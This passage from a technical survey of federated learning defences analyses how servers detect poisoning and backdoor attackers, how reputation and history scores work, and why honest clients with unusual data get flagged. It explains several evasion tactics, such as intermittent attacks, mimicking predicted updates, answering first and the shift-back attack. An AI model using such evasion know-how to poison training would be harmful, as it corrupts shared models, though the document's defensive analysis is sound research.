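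Detection was generally worse with plain averaging, probably because attackers can then distort the combined update that the server uses to estimate the Hessian. In the example with three clients, the gradients of A and B rise by 1 while C's falls by 1. Their average rises by only 1/3, so the server would estimate a Hessian of 1/3 instead of 1.

Removing the flagged clients often restored the model almost completely. Under the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, the model reached 27.8% accuracy with median aggregation alone. Adding FLDetector raised this to 65.9%, about the same as the 65.8% reached with only the honest clients. Against "A little is enough", FLDetector missed two of the 28 malicious clients, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 95.2% to 1.8% because median aggregation tolerated the two that remained.

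With plain averaging, the backdoor still worked when FLDetector missed only a few malicious clients. On MNIST, 28 clients sent backdoor updates multiplied by 100. FLDetector missed about three of these clients, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.8% to 99.6%.

Detecting attackers doesn't always require predicting clients' updates. A variant of FLDetector that scored clients only by the length of their updates classified every client correctly on CIFAR-10 when the attackers enlarged their updates and the server used the median. Against the "A little is enough" attack, whose updates have an ordinary length, the variant was 47% accurate, compared with 87% for FLDetector.

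FLDetector's accuracy falls when too many clients are malicious, and the limit depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with median aggregation, accuracy began to fall when more than 30 of 100 clients were malicious under the untargeted attack, and more than 20 under "A little is enough". It also fell once the data became too non-IID. An attacker that knows the formula can keep its updates close to the server's predictions. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this lowered detection accuracy but also weakened the attack.

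The theorem covers a much narrower case than the experiments. It assumes IID data, plain averaging, a small step size and malicious clients that reverse the sign of their true update in every round. Under those conditions, an honest client has a lower expected score than a malicious one. The theorem does not establish how often their actual scores will overlap, so it gives no error rate.

### How long should the window be?

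A longer window averages out more noise but reacts more slowly. Suppose an honest client's gap in each round follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where 0 is the normal level, and an attack raises the mean to 1. The server averages the last $N$ gaps and flags any client whose average exceeds 0.5. An honest client's average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$, so the server flags it with probability

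$$P(Z > 0.5\sqrt N)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. After $k$ rounds of attack, the attacker's expected average is $k/N$ until the window is full.

| Window $N$ | Honest client flagged at one check | Rounds until the attacker's expected average exceeds 0.5 | Attacker flagged at the end of a ten-round attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 13% | 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 6 | 94% |
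| 25 | 0.6% | 13 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 26 | 2% |

With 72 honest clients, a window of 10 rounds produces about four false flags at each check, and a window of 50 produces almost none. But the 50-round window nearly always misses a 10-round attack, because the other 40 rounds of good behaviour dilute it.

Short windows look even less reliable when the server checks clients repeatedly. A training run of 1,000 rounds contains 100 separate windows of ten, and the server has a 99.7% chance of flagging an honest client in at least one of them. FLDetector clusters the scores instead of using a fixed threshold, so these figures are not its error rates. Zhang and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped slightly when the window was too short, because the scores fluctuated.

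A server can avoid choosing a single window length by using two, as SafeguardSGD does. It could also set a higher threshold for the short window, to catch strong attacks quickly, and use the long window to catch weak but persistent ones.

### Attackers that pause

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers that were active for 50 rounds out of every 100. The attackers' suspicion scores rose quickly when an attack began and returned to about the honest level when it stopped. Pausing would not have prevented detection, because FLDetector could identify the attackers at around round 60, ten rounds into the first attack. But if a short attack escapes detection, the score no longer reflects it once the window has moved past it.

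A client also stands out when it switches between attacking and working honestly. In the example with three clients, suppose C stops attacking after round 1 and sends its true gradient, −4, in round 2. The server predicted 6, so the gap is 10, five times as large as if C had kept attacking. An attack lasting one round can therefore produce two large gaps, one when it starts and one when it ends.

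Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, tested a history check against backdoor attackers that poisoned their data only in every third round. The server keeps a moving average of each client's past updates and flags clients whose new update points in a different direction from it. A second check looks only at the current round and flags clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. With two malicious clients among 20, half of whom trained in each round, the backdoor's success rates were:

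| Checks used | Pictures of clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Current round only | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| History only | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Both | 2.6% | 4.2% |

The history check worked about as well as the other check, but adding it to that check made no consistent difference. The data in this comparison were IID, which probably made the attackers easier to find within a single round.

### Reputation from counting verdicts

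A server can also keep a much simpler record of only the verdicts from a single-round test. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) describes one version, called Adaptive Federated Averaging. In each round, the server compares every client's model with the weighted average of all of them, discards outliers and repeats the comparison until it finds no more. It then records each client as good or bad.

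They treat these verdicts as noisy observations of a hidden quantity, the probability that the client provides a good update. This structure is called a hidden Markov model, but here the calculation reduces to counting. Every client starts with three imaginary good verdicts and three bad ones. After $n_g$ real good verdicts and $n_b$ bad ones, its estimated quality is

$$p = \frac{3 + n_g}{6 + n_g + n_b}$$

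The server multiplies the client's usual weight in the average by $p$. A new client's estimated quality starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.81 after ten good rounds or falls to 0.27 after five bad ones. The server permanently blocks a client when the probability that its true quality is 0.5 or less exceeds a threshold.

Muñoz-González and colleagues mostly give the threshold for blocking a client as 0.95, but once as 0.5. A new client would be blocked after one bad round at 0.5 but only after six at 0.95, since the formula gives a probability of 0.945 after five bad rounds and 0.967 after six. They report a minimum of five, which is much closer to six than to one, so they almost certainly used 0.95.

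In their tests, 30% of the clients were bad and all unblocked clients took part in every round. The server blocked every client that sent random updates, usually after five rounds. It also blocked every client that mislabelled its data, except on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, where it blocked 90%. It blocked every client with noisy data on three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it blocked only 20% of them with ten clients and 2.7% with 100. The noisy clients it missed did no measurable harm to the model. Because clients with noisy data are honest, the blocks on the other datasets count as false positives. The detection results don't include how often the server blocked clients with good data.

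The counts of good and bad verdicts never decay, so a client's early good verdicts can offset later bad ones. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that an attacker may behave well to gain trust and attack later. Under Adaptive Federated Averaging, a client with 100 good verdicts would need about 125 bad ones before the server blocked it. The server would still discard each update that failed the single-round test, but it would give nearly full weight to any poisoned update that passed. It would usually never block a client that fails the test in only a third of its rounds.

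Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, prevent clients from saving up credit. Their server groups each round's updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It then changes the penalty score $\pi$ of each client:

$$\pi \leftarrow \begin{cases} \pi + p & \text{if the client is in the suspicious cluster} \\ \max(0, \pi - r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is a fixed penalty and $r$ a fixed reward. The server leaves out clients whose score is above zero and can permanently ban those that pass a higher threshold. Because the score can't fall below zero, 100 good rounds give a client no more protection than one.

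Syros and colleagues do not report the values of $p$ and $r$, which determine whether the score can identify intermittent attackers. If the server flags a client in a share $q$ of rounds, the client's score tends to grow when $q > r/(p + r)$. With $p = r$, the server must flag the client in more than half of rounds, so the score of an attacker that poisons every third round keeps returning to zero. With $p = 3r$, the server only has to flag the client in more than a quarter of rounds, and the same attacker's score grows by $r$ every three rounds. The score of an honest client with unusual data also grows if the clustering wrongly flags it that often.

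The record is also meant to protect the occasional round with a malicious majority, when the smaller cluster contains the honest clients. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20, malicious clients are the majority in about one round in ten. Syros and colleagues put it at one in three because they misapplied a probability bound.

DROP has a third stage, which retrains the global model on synthetic data to remove hidden backdoors. A lighter version, DROPlet, has only the clustering and the record. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, DROPlet reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.1% when poisoned examples made up 2.5% of a malicious client's data, but the backdoor succeeded 91.3% of the time when they made up 1.25%. The clustering did not separate updates with so little poison from normal ones, so the record had little to accumulate. Adding the retraining stage cut the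 91.3% success rate to 1.3% but reduced the model's accuracy from 87% to 76%. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, the backdoor succeeded at least 80% of the time against both versions.

These results do not isolate the value of the record, because Syros and colleagues never tested the clustering without it.

Some servers evaluate only the round as a whole. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every client that took part in a bad round loses reputation, which it slowly regains in good rounds. Suppose a server picks 10 of 100 clients for each round and any malicious client spoils the round. About 9% of an honest client's rounds are bad if there is one attacker, but about 39% are bad if there are five, and its reputation then recovers much less easily.

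### Watching the reported loss

Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, use a record that contains no updates. Each client reports its average training loss $\ell_i^t$, and the server calculates the relative change since the last round:

$$\Delta_i^t = \frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A very large change suggests poisoning. A very small one suggests that the client is not really training, unless its loss is already low. When the server flags a client, it sets a counter for that client to a fixed number. The counter drops by one each round without a new flag, and the client has less weight until the counter reaches zero. An attacker that alternates between good and bad rounds therefore stays at reduced weight for a while,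 and an honest client flagged by mistake eventually regains its normal weight.

The server relies on clients to report their own losses, which is a weakness because a malicious client can send a poisoned update and report a loss that falls by a plausible 5% every round.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on MNIST for 20 rounds with five clients, one of which was malicious and reported false losses. The final accuracy was 84% with the method and 41% with plain averaging. It is unclear why false losses would harm plain averaging, which doesn't use them. The malicious client may also have changed its update, but the description of the attack mentions only the loss. The experiment is weak evidence that the method can identify dishonest clients, because it gives no false positive or false negative rate.

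### What a missed round does to the score

Most of these tests had every client present in every round. When a client misses some rounds, its score can change even though its behaviour hasn't:

| Method | While the client is away | When it returns |
|---|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD | Its sum stops growing while the others' sums continue | It can look like an outlier |
| FLDetector | The server has no new update to predict from | The prediction is out of date |
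| Adaptive Federated Averaging | Its counts stay the same | It has the same weight as before |
| DROP | Its penalty stays the same, or falls if the server applies the formula to absent clients | Staying away may have cleared its record |
| Loss monitoring | The server receives no loss | Several rounds of progress can look like a sudden change |

In the FLDetector example, suppose B sends −6 at $w = 0$, misses the rounds at $w = 1$ and $w = 2$, and returns at $w = 3$, where its honest update is −3. If the server adds only the latest change in the model to B's old update, it predicts −5, and B's gap is 2, the same as the attacker's in the table. Using the whole change since B's last visit gives the correct prediction of −3. But the prediction error caused by an inaccurate Hessian then grows with the distance the model has moved. If the Hessian estimate were 1.1 instead of 1, B's gap would be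 0.1 after the model had moved by 1, and 1 after it had moved by 10.

Loss monitoring has a similar problem. If an honest client's loss falls by 5% per round, it will have fallen by about 40% after ten rounds. A threshold set for consecutive rounds could flag that drop as an attack.

Adaptive Federated Averaging freezes a client's counts while it is absent, so an absence of any length leaves the server's estimate of its reliability unchanged. This is fair to a hospital whose computer broke down, but it also lets an attacker with a good record leave and return with that record unchanged. *FLARE* (2025) instead includes participation rate and the variance of response times in a client's reputation. An honest phone with a poor connection may then get a lower reputation than a malicious one that is always online.

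For phones that take part only once, *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) offers a partial substitute for a history. It compares new updates with a baseline of updates that the server accepted earlier from any client. If the server accepted poisoned updates while building the baseline, similar updates will look normal later.

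## How can an attacker be told from an honest client with unusual data?

The updates alone are often not enough to tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. An honest hospital with rare patients, a phone with a scratched lens and an attacker can all send updates that differ from the rest in the same way. Several methods separate them in experiments, but mostly because the simulated attackers differed from the simulated faults in ways that real ones may not.

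### One signature, several causes

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that this ambiguity leaves any algorithm with some error in the worst case. If a share $\delta$ of clients is malicious and the average squared distance of honest clients' gradients from their mean is at most $\zeta^2$, the squared gradient norm can remain at least on the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, however long training lasts. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) likewise attributes the problem mainly to differences between clients' data, and notes that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless those differences are bounded.

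Honest clients can even look like sign-flippers, which reverse their updates. In the earlier example, half the clients have data best fit by 0 and half by 1. When the model is far away, at $w = -5$, their gradients are −5 and −6, which point the same way. At the best compromise, $w = 0.5$, the gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, so each half looks like a reversed copy of the other. In general, honest gradients add up to zero at the best model, so some must point away from the server's reference direction unless they are all zero or at right angles to it.

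A model with enough parameters may avoid this problem by fitting every client's data at once. All honest gradients then shrink towards zero as training goes on, so an attack stands out increasingly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the optimum if the share of malicious clients is small enough.

Bad sensors can also make honest clients look like attackers. *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (2024) finds honest clients with noisy data by splitting all clients into two clusters by gradient length. Gradient length is also a standard test for attackers, so a client in the unusual cluster could be an attacker or an honest client with noisy data. *GShield* (2025) filters out malicious and low-quality updates together, without distinguishing between them.

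### What the model loses

The cost of excluding unusual clients shows up even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients, on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before:

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, IID data | Accuracy, non-IID data | Non-IID, after averaging in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
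| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |

On non-IID data, models trained with the three robust rules learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. Their accuracy could stay above 80% only because those digits also made up most of the test images.

The last column shows their remedy, called bucketing. The server averages the updates in random pairs before it applies the robust rule, which makes the inputs more alike. One malicious client can corrupt a pair's average, so the malicious share of the inputs may double. Bucketing protects clients with rare data but does not identify which clients are malicious.

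An attacker can exploit the same weakness by copying an honest client's update. When five of 25 clients did this on non-IID data, accuracy was 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, compared with 93% with plain averaging. Testing the content of the copied update can't reveal the attack, because that content is the same as the honest client's.

The honest clients mistaken for attackers are often those the model already serves badly. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites Touat and colleagues' finding that classical robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, especially from minority groups. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a kind of training that gives more weight to clients with high losses. Each client multiplies its update by its loss, so the worst-served honest clients send some of the longest updates. A filter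 based on length rejected 22% to 36% of the honest updates in the top fifth by loss, and up to 92% under the attack that caused the most errors. It caught only 61% to 69% of the malicious updates.

### MUD-HoG's two histories

Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, propose a method that tries to name the kind of client instead of just flagging it. MUD-HoG, short for "Malicious and Unreliable Client Detection using History of Gradients", keeps two records of each client. If $g_i^t$ is the update from client $i$ in round $t$, then at round $\tau$ the short history is the mean of the last three updates and the long history is the sum of all of them:

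$$s_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=\tau-3}^{\tau-1} g_i^t, \qquad h_i = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} g_i^t$$

The short history smooths out random variation in a single round, and the long history is meant to reveal a client's goal. The server needs to store only four vectors per client: the last three updates and the running sum.

The server then removes one kind of client at a time:

1. **Sign-flippers.** It takes the median of all short histories and flags every client whose short history has a negative cosine with it.
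2. **Noise-adders.** It clusters the remaining short histories. The smaller group should contain both the clients that add random noise to their updates and the unreliable ones. The server sorts this group by distance from the median of the larger group, finds the widest gap, and flags the clients beyond it.
3. **Label-flippers.** These clients train on deliberately mislabelled examples. The server splits the remaining long histories into two clusters and flags the smaller one.
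4. **Unreliable clients.** It recalculates the median short history, sorts the remaining clients by their cosine with it, and again cuts at the widest gap. Clients below the gap are unreliable.
5. **Normal clients.** Everyone left is normal.

The order matters because unreliable clients resemble attackers that add noise, and are easier to identify once the attackers have been removed. The server discards updates from malicious clients and halves the weight of those from unreliable ones. It confirms that a client is malicious only after flagging it in two consecutive rounds.

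Steps 3 and 4 are flawed because almost any group of clients can be split into two clusters or at its widest gap. Suppose the last four clients have cosines of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.92 with the median. The widest gap is between 0.95 and 0.92, so the server labels the fourth client unreliable even if all four are normal. Waiting for a second round helps if a different client comes last each time, but a client with rare data will probably come last again.

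### What MUD-HoG achieved

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with classes spread unevenly across 40 clients. Training lasted 40 rounds. In the hardest setting, 19 clients (47.5%) were malicious and four (10%) were unreliable. The unreliable clients imitated cheap phones by blurring half their images and training on a random 30% of their data.

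They reported detection for a setting with 11 malicious clients:

| Kind of client | First firm detection, MNIST | Detection ratio, MNIST | First firm detection, Fashion-MNIST | Detection ratio, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flippers | Round 4 | 90% | Round 4 | 90% |
| Noise-adders | Round 4 | 90% | Round 4 | 90% |
| Label-flippers, one class | Round 5 | 87.5% | Round 6 | 85% |
| Label-flippers, three classes | Round 4 | 90% | Round 6 | 85% |
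| Unreliable | Round 5 | 87.5% | Round 6 | 85% |

For each kind of client, the detection ratio is the share of client-rounds in which the server correctly detected those clients, counting the rounds before detection was possible. Gupta and colleagues give 90% as the maximum, because the server cannot make a firm decision before round 4. Every figure in the table equals $(40-k)/40$, where $k$ is the round of first detection. For each kind, the server therefore seems to have detected all the clients in the same round and kept detecting them in every later round.

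However, the ratio doesn't count false positives, so a method that flagged all 40 clients from round 4 onwards would also score 90%. Gupta and colleagues report precision and recall for the classes of images that the attackers targeted, but not for clients.

The model's accuracy is indirect evidence that MUD-HoG did not exclude too many honest clients. As the share of malicious clients rose from 12.5% to 47.5%, accuracy on MNIST fell by about half a percentage point with MUD-HoG and by 9 to 12 points with the geometric median. But MUD-HoG's lead was never more than 1.5 points over the second-best method, which was MultiKrum on MNIST and the median on Fashion-MNIST. Neither of these methods determines why an update is unusual.

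The method assumes that attackers are a minority of clients and attack in every round. It is not designed for backdoor attacks, and Gupta and colleagues leave clients that change roles during training to future work.

### False accusations in a retest

A later comparison reports some of the missing false positives. Rahman, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Untargeted Attacks and Mitigating Unreliable Updates in Federated Learning*, compared MUD-HoG with MineDetect, their own method for networks of underground mines. Of the 40 clients in the MNIST test, three were sign-flippers and four were honest clients with noisy data. From round 4 on, MUD-HoG flagged six clients as sign-flippers, of which three were real sign-flippers and three were honest clients with noisy data.

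The detector wrongly flagged three of 37 honest clients as sign-flippers, an overall false positive rate of 8%. Among honest clients with noisy data, the rate was 75%, so an average over all honest clients can hide a much higher rate in one group.

MUD-HoG also did poorly at finding unreliable clients. In rounds 4 to 6 it labelled nine clients unreliable, of which two were unreliable, three were noise-adders and four were normal. These results need some caution, though, because Rahman and colleagues' retest may not have followed MUD-HoG's published order of tests exactly. Their tables list several clients under two headings at once, which that order should make impossible.

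MineDetect uses a running average in which each new update counts for half. On MNIST, it made few false accusations after the first round and found most or all of the unreliable clients. In round 1, however, all eight clients it labelled unreliable were actually attackers or normal clients. Better detection didn't always produce a better model. MineDetect's accuracy on MNIST averaged 90.9% over ten rounds, against 93.0% for MultiKrum.

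### Rescuing honest suspects

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to handle backdoors, which MUD-HoG leaves out, and to clear honest clients that a first test has flagged by mistake. The server finds the five model layers where clients' updates differ most in direction. It clusters the clients using only those layers, trusts the largest cluster and treats the other clients as suspects. It then scores how each client's model deviates from the average in relation to the average update, and keeps a running mean of that score over the rounds, so that a client whose data looked odd once can recover but a persistent attacker should not. The server uses this record both to clear suspects and to remove clients from the trusted group.

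In the main tests, four of 20 clients were malicious. FedSurrogate caught 98.8% to 100% of them on four image datasets and wrongly flagged 1.1% to 9.1% of honest clients. FLAME, the closest competitor that also stopped the backdoors consistently, wrongly flagged 31% to 32%, or about five of the 16 honest clients in a typical round. On CIFAR-100, the model reached 66.7% accuracy with FedSurrogate and 56.8% with FLAME. False positives probably don't explain the whole gap, because FLAME also adds noise to the model.

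Abacha and colleagues claim that FedSurrogate had the lowest false positive rate in every test, but several methods that missed most attackers had lower rates. In one test, FoolsGold, an older method, caught 99.8% of attackers with a false positive rate of 1.0%, against 7.9% for FedSurrogate. Abacha and colleagues also write that honest clients score high, which contradicts their rule of clearing suspects with low scores.

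The rule clears only suspects whose scores are at or below the suspects' median, so it clears five out of nine. Those five can be exactly the honest clients if the other four are attackers, but if all nine are honest, four honest clients remain under suspicion. An attack confined to a few layers raised the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%. When 45% of clients were malicious, the defence failed and the backdoor worked 75% of the time.

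### Malicious and faulty clients in pathology

*ASMR* (Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) tested attacks and honest faults side by side. Ten simulated clients trained a model to classify images of colorectal tissue. Some clients attacked by adding noise to their updates or reversing them. Others trained honestly on images with simulated defects, such as grease spots or blood cells covering the tissue.

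ASMR measures how close each client's update is to the others. It averages the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from that update to all the rest, and takes the inverse as the client's density. A client's outlier factor is the average density of the other clients divided by its own. The server sorts the clients by this factor and excludes those above the widest gap, so the number to exclude doesn't have to be set in advance.

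Suppose seven clients are at a distance of 0.1 from one another, and three are at a distance of 1 from everyone. The seven each have an average distance of 0.4 and a density of 2.5, while the three each have a density of 1. The outlier factor is 0.8 for the seven and about 2.2 for the three, so the server excludes the three. It would still exclude all three if one were an honest hospital whose unusual patients put its update at right angles to the others.

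| Malfunctioning clients | Caught, always three | Honest clients flagged, always three | Caught, varying number | Honest clients flagged, varying number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Reversed updates | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Image defects | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mixture | 95.6% | 0.6% | 98.0% | 4.0% |

These results are excellent, but for an easier problem. Konstantin and colleagues divided the images among the clients at random, so no honest client had unusual data. ASMR also excludes both malicious and faulty clients without trying to tell them apart.

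The tests also don't show what happens when every client is honest. ASMR excludes someone even then, because there is still a widest gap. In the tests where the number of malfunctioning clients varied, four clients each had a 75% chance of malfunctioning, so all four behaved in only $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%, of rounds.

### When attackers are rare

In these experiments, a fifth to nearly half of the clients were usually malicious or faulty. When attackers are rare, most flags are wrong, as an earlier example showed. Even if a detector misses none of 10 attackers among 1,000 clients, at a false positive rate of 5% only

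$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.05 \times 990} \approx 17\%$$

of the flagged clients are attackers. The same calculation for other false positive rates, again assuming no misses, gives:

| False positive rate | Flags that are correct, 20% malicious | Flags that are correct, 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (FedSurrogate at its best) | 96% | 48% |
| 5% | 83% | 17% |
| 9.1% (FedSurrogate at its worst) | 73% | 10% |
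| 32% (FLAME) | 44% | 3% |

A server might try to fix this by requiring flags in two consecutive rounds, as MUD-HoG does. If false flags were independent from round to round, only 0.25% of honest clients would get two in a row, and 80% of the clients flagged twice would be attackers. But a client's unusual data stay unusual from one round to the next, and if the same 50 honest clients stand out every time, attackers still make up 17% of the flagged clients however many rounds the server waits. FLDetector avoids part of this problem by comparing each client with its own past.

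### Exclude, or count for less?

Excluding suspects is harmful when most of them are honest. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that permanent removal could shut out honest clients. *MURIM* (2025), which screens clients by a reliability score, found that overly strict thresholds excluded honest clients and lowered accuracy. With IID data, no threshold removed an honest client.

Giving suspected clients less weight is a compromise between excluding them and trusting them fully. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, the only one with rare-disease patients sends a 10, and the average is 1. If the server halves that hospital's weight but still divides by ten, the average falls to 0.5. The model then learns about the disease more slowly instead of not at all.

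However, halving a client's weight is a poor defence against a strong attack. If the tenth client sends −100 where the others send 1, halving its weight only changes the average from −9.1 to −4.1. An attacker that knows the rule can also double its update to cancel the penalty. Limiting every value to between −10 and 10 before halving the weight brings the average to 0.4 and leaves the hospital's 10 within the limit.

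FedSurrogate gives cleared suspects a weight of 0.7. For the remaining suspects, it replaces the suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3. If a flagged client was honest, this keeps some of its work. But anything the replaced layers had learned about the rare disease is lost, since no trusted client has learned it.

There is little evidence that down-weighting helps. Gupta and colleagues' main experiments always give unreliable clients half weight and don't compare this with excluding them. The unreliable clients also held blurred images of ordinary digits and clothes, so leaving them out would have done the model little harm.

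### Real differences and tuned thresholds

Some attackers can't be distinguished from honest clients by their behaviour. A client that deliberately labels its 1s as 7s and a client whose faulty scanning software does the same have identical data and send the same update. MUD-HoG would classify both as attackers. Excluding both may be right for the model, but being flagged this way is not evidence that a client is dishonest.

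MUD-HoG separates noise-adders from unreliable clients by how much they deviate, and assumes that attackers deviate more. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a tendency, not a clear-cut boundary. A simulation by Konstantin and colleagues suggests that the assumption doesn't always hold. In it, image defects cut the model's accuracy by 50% to 60%, while a noise attack cut it by only 20% to 30%.

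In FedSurrogate's tests, attackers not only had poisoned data but also trained for five passes over their data in each round, while honest clients made two. The extra passes may have made the attackers' updates easier to spot. The results also depend on a threshold that Abacha and colleagues chose on CIFAR-10, one of the datasets they used for the main tests. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 24.7% to 3.7%.

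A threshold can also fix the number of suspects in advance. In *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning*, Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino (2024) score each client by its loss and exclude those above a limit. They suggest using the mean or the median score as the limit. The median would exclude about half the clients, as in SafeFL's median-loss rule. An honest client with difficult data also has a high loss, so either limit can exclude it too. They tested the method by altering the model weights of two clients out of ten.

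FUSE comes closest to using a real difference between attackers and honest clients with unusual data. If honest clients differ only in how common each class is in their data, every honest update is approximately a mixture of the updates that each class would produce alone. The server can calculate those single-class updates from 20 trusted examples per class. A hospital with mostly rare cases still sends a possible mixture, but a reversed update would need negative amounts of some classes. FUSE first rejects updates whose class amounts add up to an implausibly large total, then those that fit no possible mixture. On four datasets, it rejected 0% to 10% of the honest updates with the highest losses and 86% to 99.8% of malicious updates.

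A bad camera breaks the assumption, because it changes what the images in each class look like. FUSE also needs a rejection budget, which Sun and colleagues set at four updates per round. When they ran it on MNIST with no attackers, it used the budget to reject updates from honest clients. It also failed to separate malicious updates from honest ones when they tested it on news articles against the attack "A little is enough". An attacker can also choose a harmful update that is a possible mixture and has a plausible size. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%, and Sun and colleagues conclude that no better threshold on the same two measurements would have stopped it.

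## What changes when clients come and go while some are dishonest?

When honest clients stop replying, the same number of malicious clients makes up a larger share of the replies. A defence that works when every client replies can therefore fail when many honest clients are offline. It can also fail by chance if the server samples only a few clients at random each round.

### Silence and lies use up the same margin

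Most robust aggregation rules need a majority of honest updates. Suppose the server invites $n$ clients, $c$ honest ones stay silent and $f$ malicious ones reply. The server receives $n - c$ updates, of which $n - c - f$ are honest, so an honest majority requires

$$n - c > 2f$$

A server that invites 100 clients can tolerate 49 malicious ones if everyone replies, but only 44 if ten honest clients stay silent. Every two honest clients that stay silent reduce the number of malicious clients it can tolerate by one.

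Accuracy suffers well before honest clients lose their majority. Bareilles and colleagues proved that when $f$ of the $m$ updates received come from malicious clients, no aggregation rule can guarantee a squared error below $f/(m - 2f)$ times the variance of the honest updates. With 40 malicious clients, this factor is 2 for 100 replies, 4 for 90 and 20 for 82.

The limit is stricter if the server can't rely on a deadline. Malicious clients may stay silent too, so to be sure of finishing, the server can wait for at most $n - f$ replies. But the $f$ missing clients may be honest and slow, in which case $f$ of the replies received are malicious. An honest majority among the replies then requires $n - f > 2f$, or $n > 3f$. With 100 clients, the server can tolerate 33 malicious ones, or 29 if ten honest clients have also crashed.

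### Attackers that answer first

Over-selection also reduces the number of malicious clients the server can tolerate. If the server invites 130 clients and keeps the first 100 updates, it treats the other 30 clients as silent. Malicious clients can make sure they are among the first 100 by skipping training and replying at once. The server can then tolerate 49 malicious clients among the 130, compared with 64 if it waited for everyone.

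*dSTAR* (Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock, 2024) proposes a filter for servers that take the fastest $k$ replies. In the first round, the server waits for every client and takes the median of their updates. It also calculates a gradient on its own validation data and records how much the median differs from that gradient in distance and direction. In later rounds, it accepts an update only if, by both measures, the update is at least as close to the server's current gradient as the median was in the first round. The server stops waiting when it has accepted $k$ updates or every client has replied.

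The simulation had 25 clients, 35% of them malicious and much faster than the rest, with $k = 8$. Without the filter, the malicious clients could have taken all eight places. On CIFAR-10, dSTAR reached 91.6% accuracy against one attack, while none of the four other robust rules exceeded 47%. Against a second attack it reached 91.1%, and two of the other rules did slightly better. The paper's text and its table disagree about which attack is which. A round took 3.8 seconds on average, half as long as when the server waited for every client. All clients had random samples of the same data, so the test doesn't show how often the filter would reject a hospital with unusual patients.

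### When the sample has a malicious majority

With 20 malicious clients among 100 and ten drawn at random per round, the probability of a malicious majority (six or more) is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.0039$$

Malicious clients are the majority in about four rounds in 1,000, and another 2.2% of rounds are ties. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one round with a malicious majority is 98%.

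The probability of a malicious majority rises if only honest clients drop out. If ten honest clients are unavailable before the draw, the 80 in the formula becomes 70 and the 100 becomes 90. If honest clients drop out after the draw, the server receives fewer than ten replies. Let $M$ be the number of malicious clients drawn and $d$ the chance that an honest client drops out. The number of honest replies then follows a binomial distribution with $10 - M$ trials and success probability $1 - d$, and malicious clients have a majority when that number is below $M$.

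| Honest clients | Rounds with a malicious majority |
|---|---|
| All available | 0.4% |
| Ten of the 80 unavailable before the draw | 0.7% |
| Each drops out after the draw with probability 10% | 1.4% |
| Each drops out after the draw with probability 20% | 2.8% |

A 10% dropout rate, the top of the range in Google's system, therefore makes such rounds more than three times as common. Most of the increase comes from rounds that start tied, because five malicious clients become the majority as soon as one of the five honest clients drops out.

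These figures apply when clients drop out at random. An attacker who can block honest clients' connections, like the one Severi and colleagues studied, could deliberately create malicious majorities.

### Why one bad round can undo the others

A median or trimmed mean follows the majority, so a malicious majority can choose the combined update. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with the shift-back attack. Malicious clients train honestly until they are a majority in some round $t$. Then they all send $w_0 - w_t$, the difference between the initial model and the current one, which moves the model back to where it started.

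The attack is also hard to anticipate, because the attackers have no record of misbehavior until then. With the penalty score of Syros and colleagues, the server could exclude them from such a round only if it had flagged them earlier.

### Drawing enough clients

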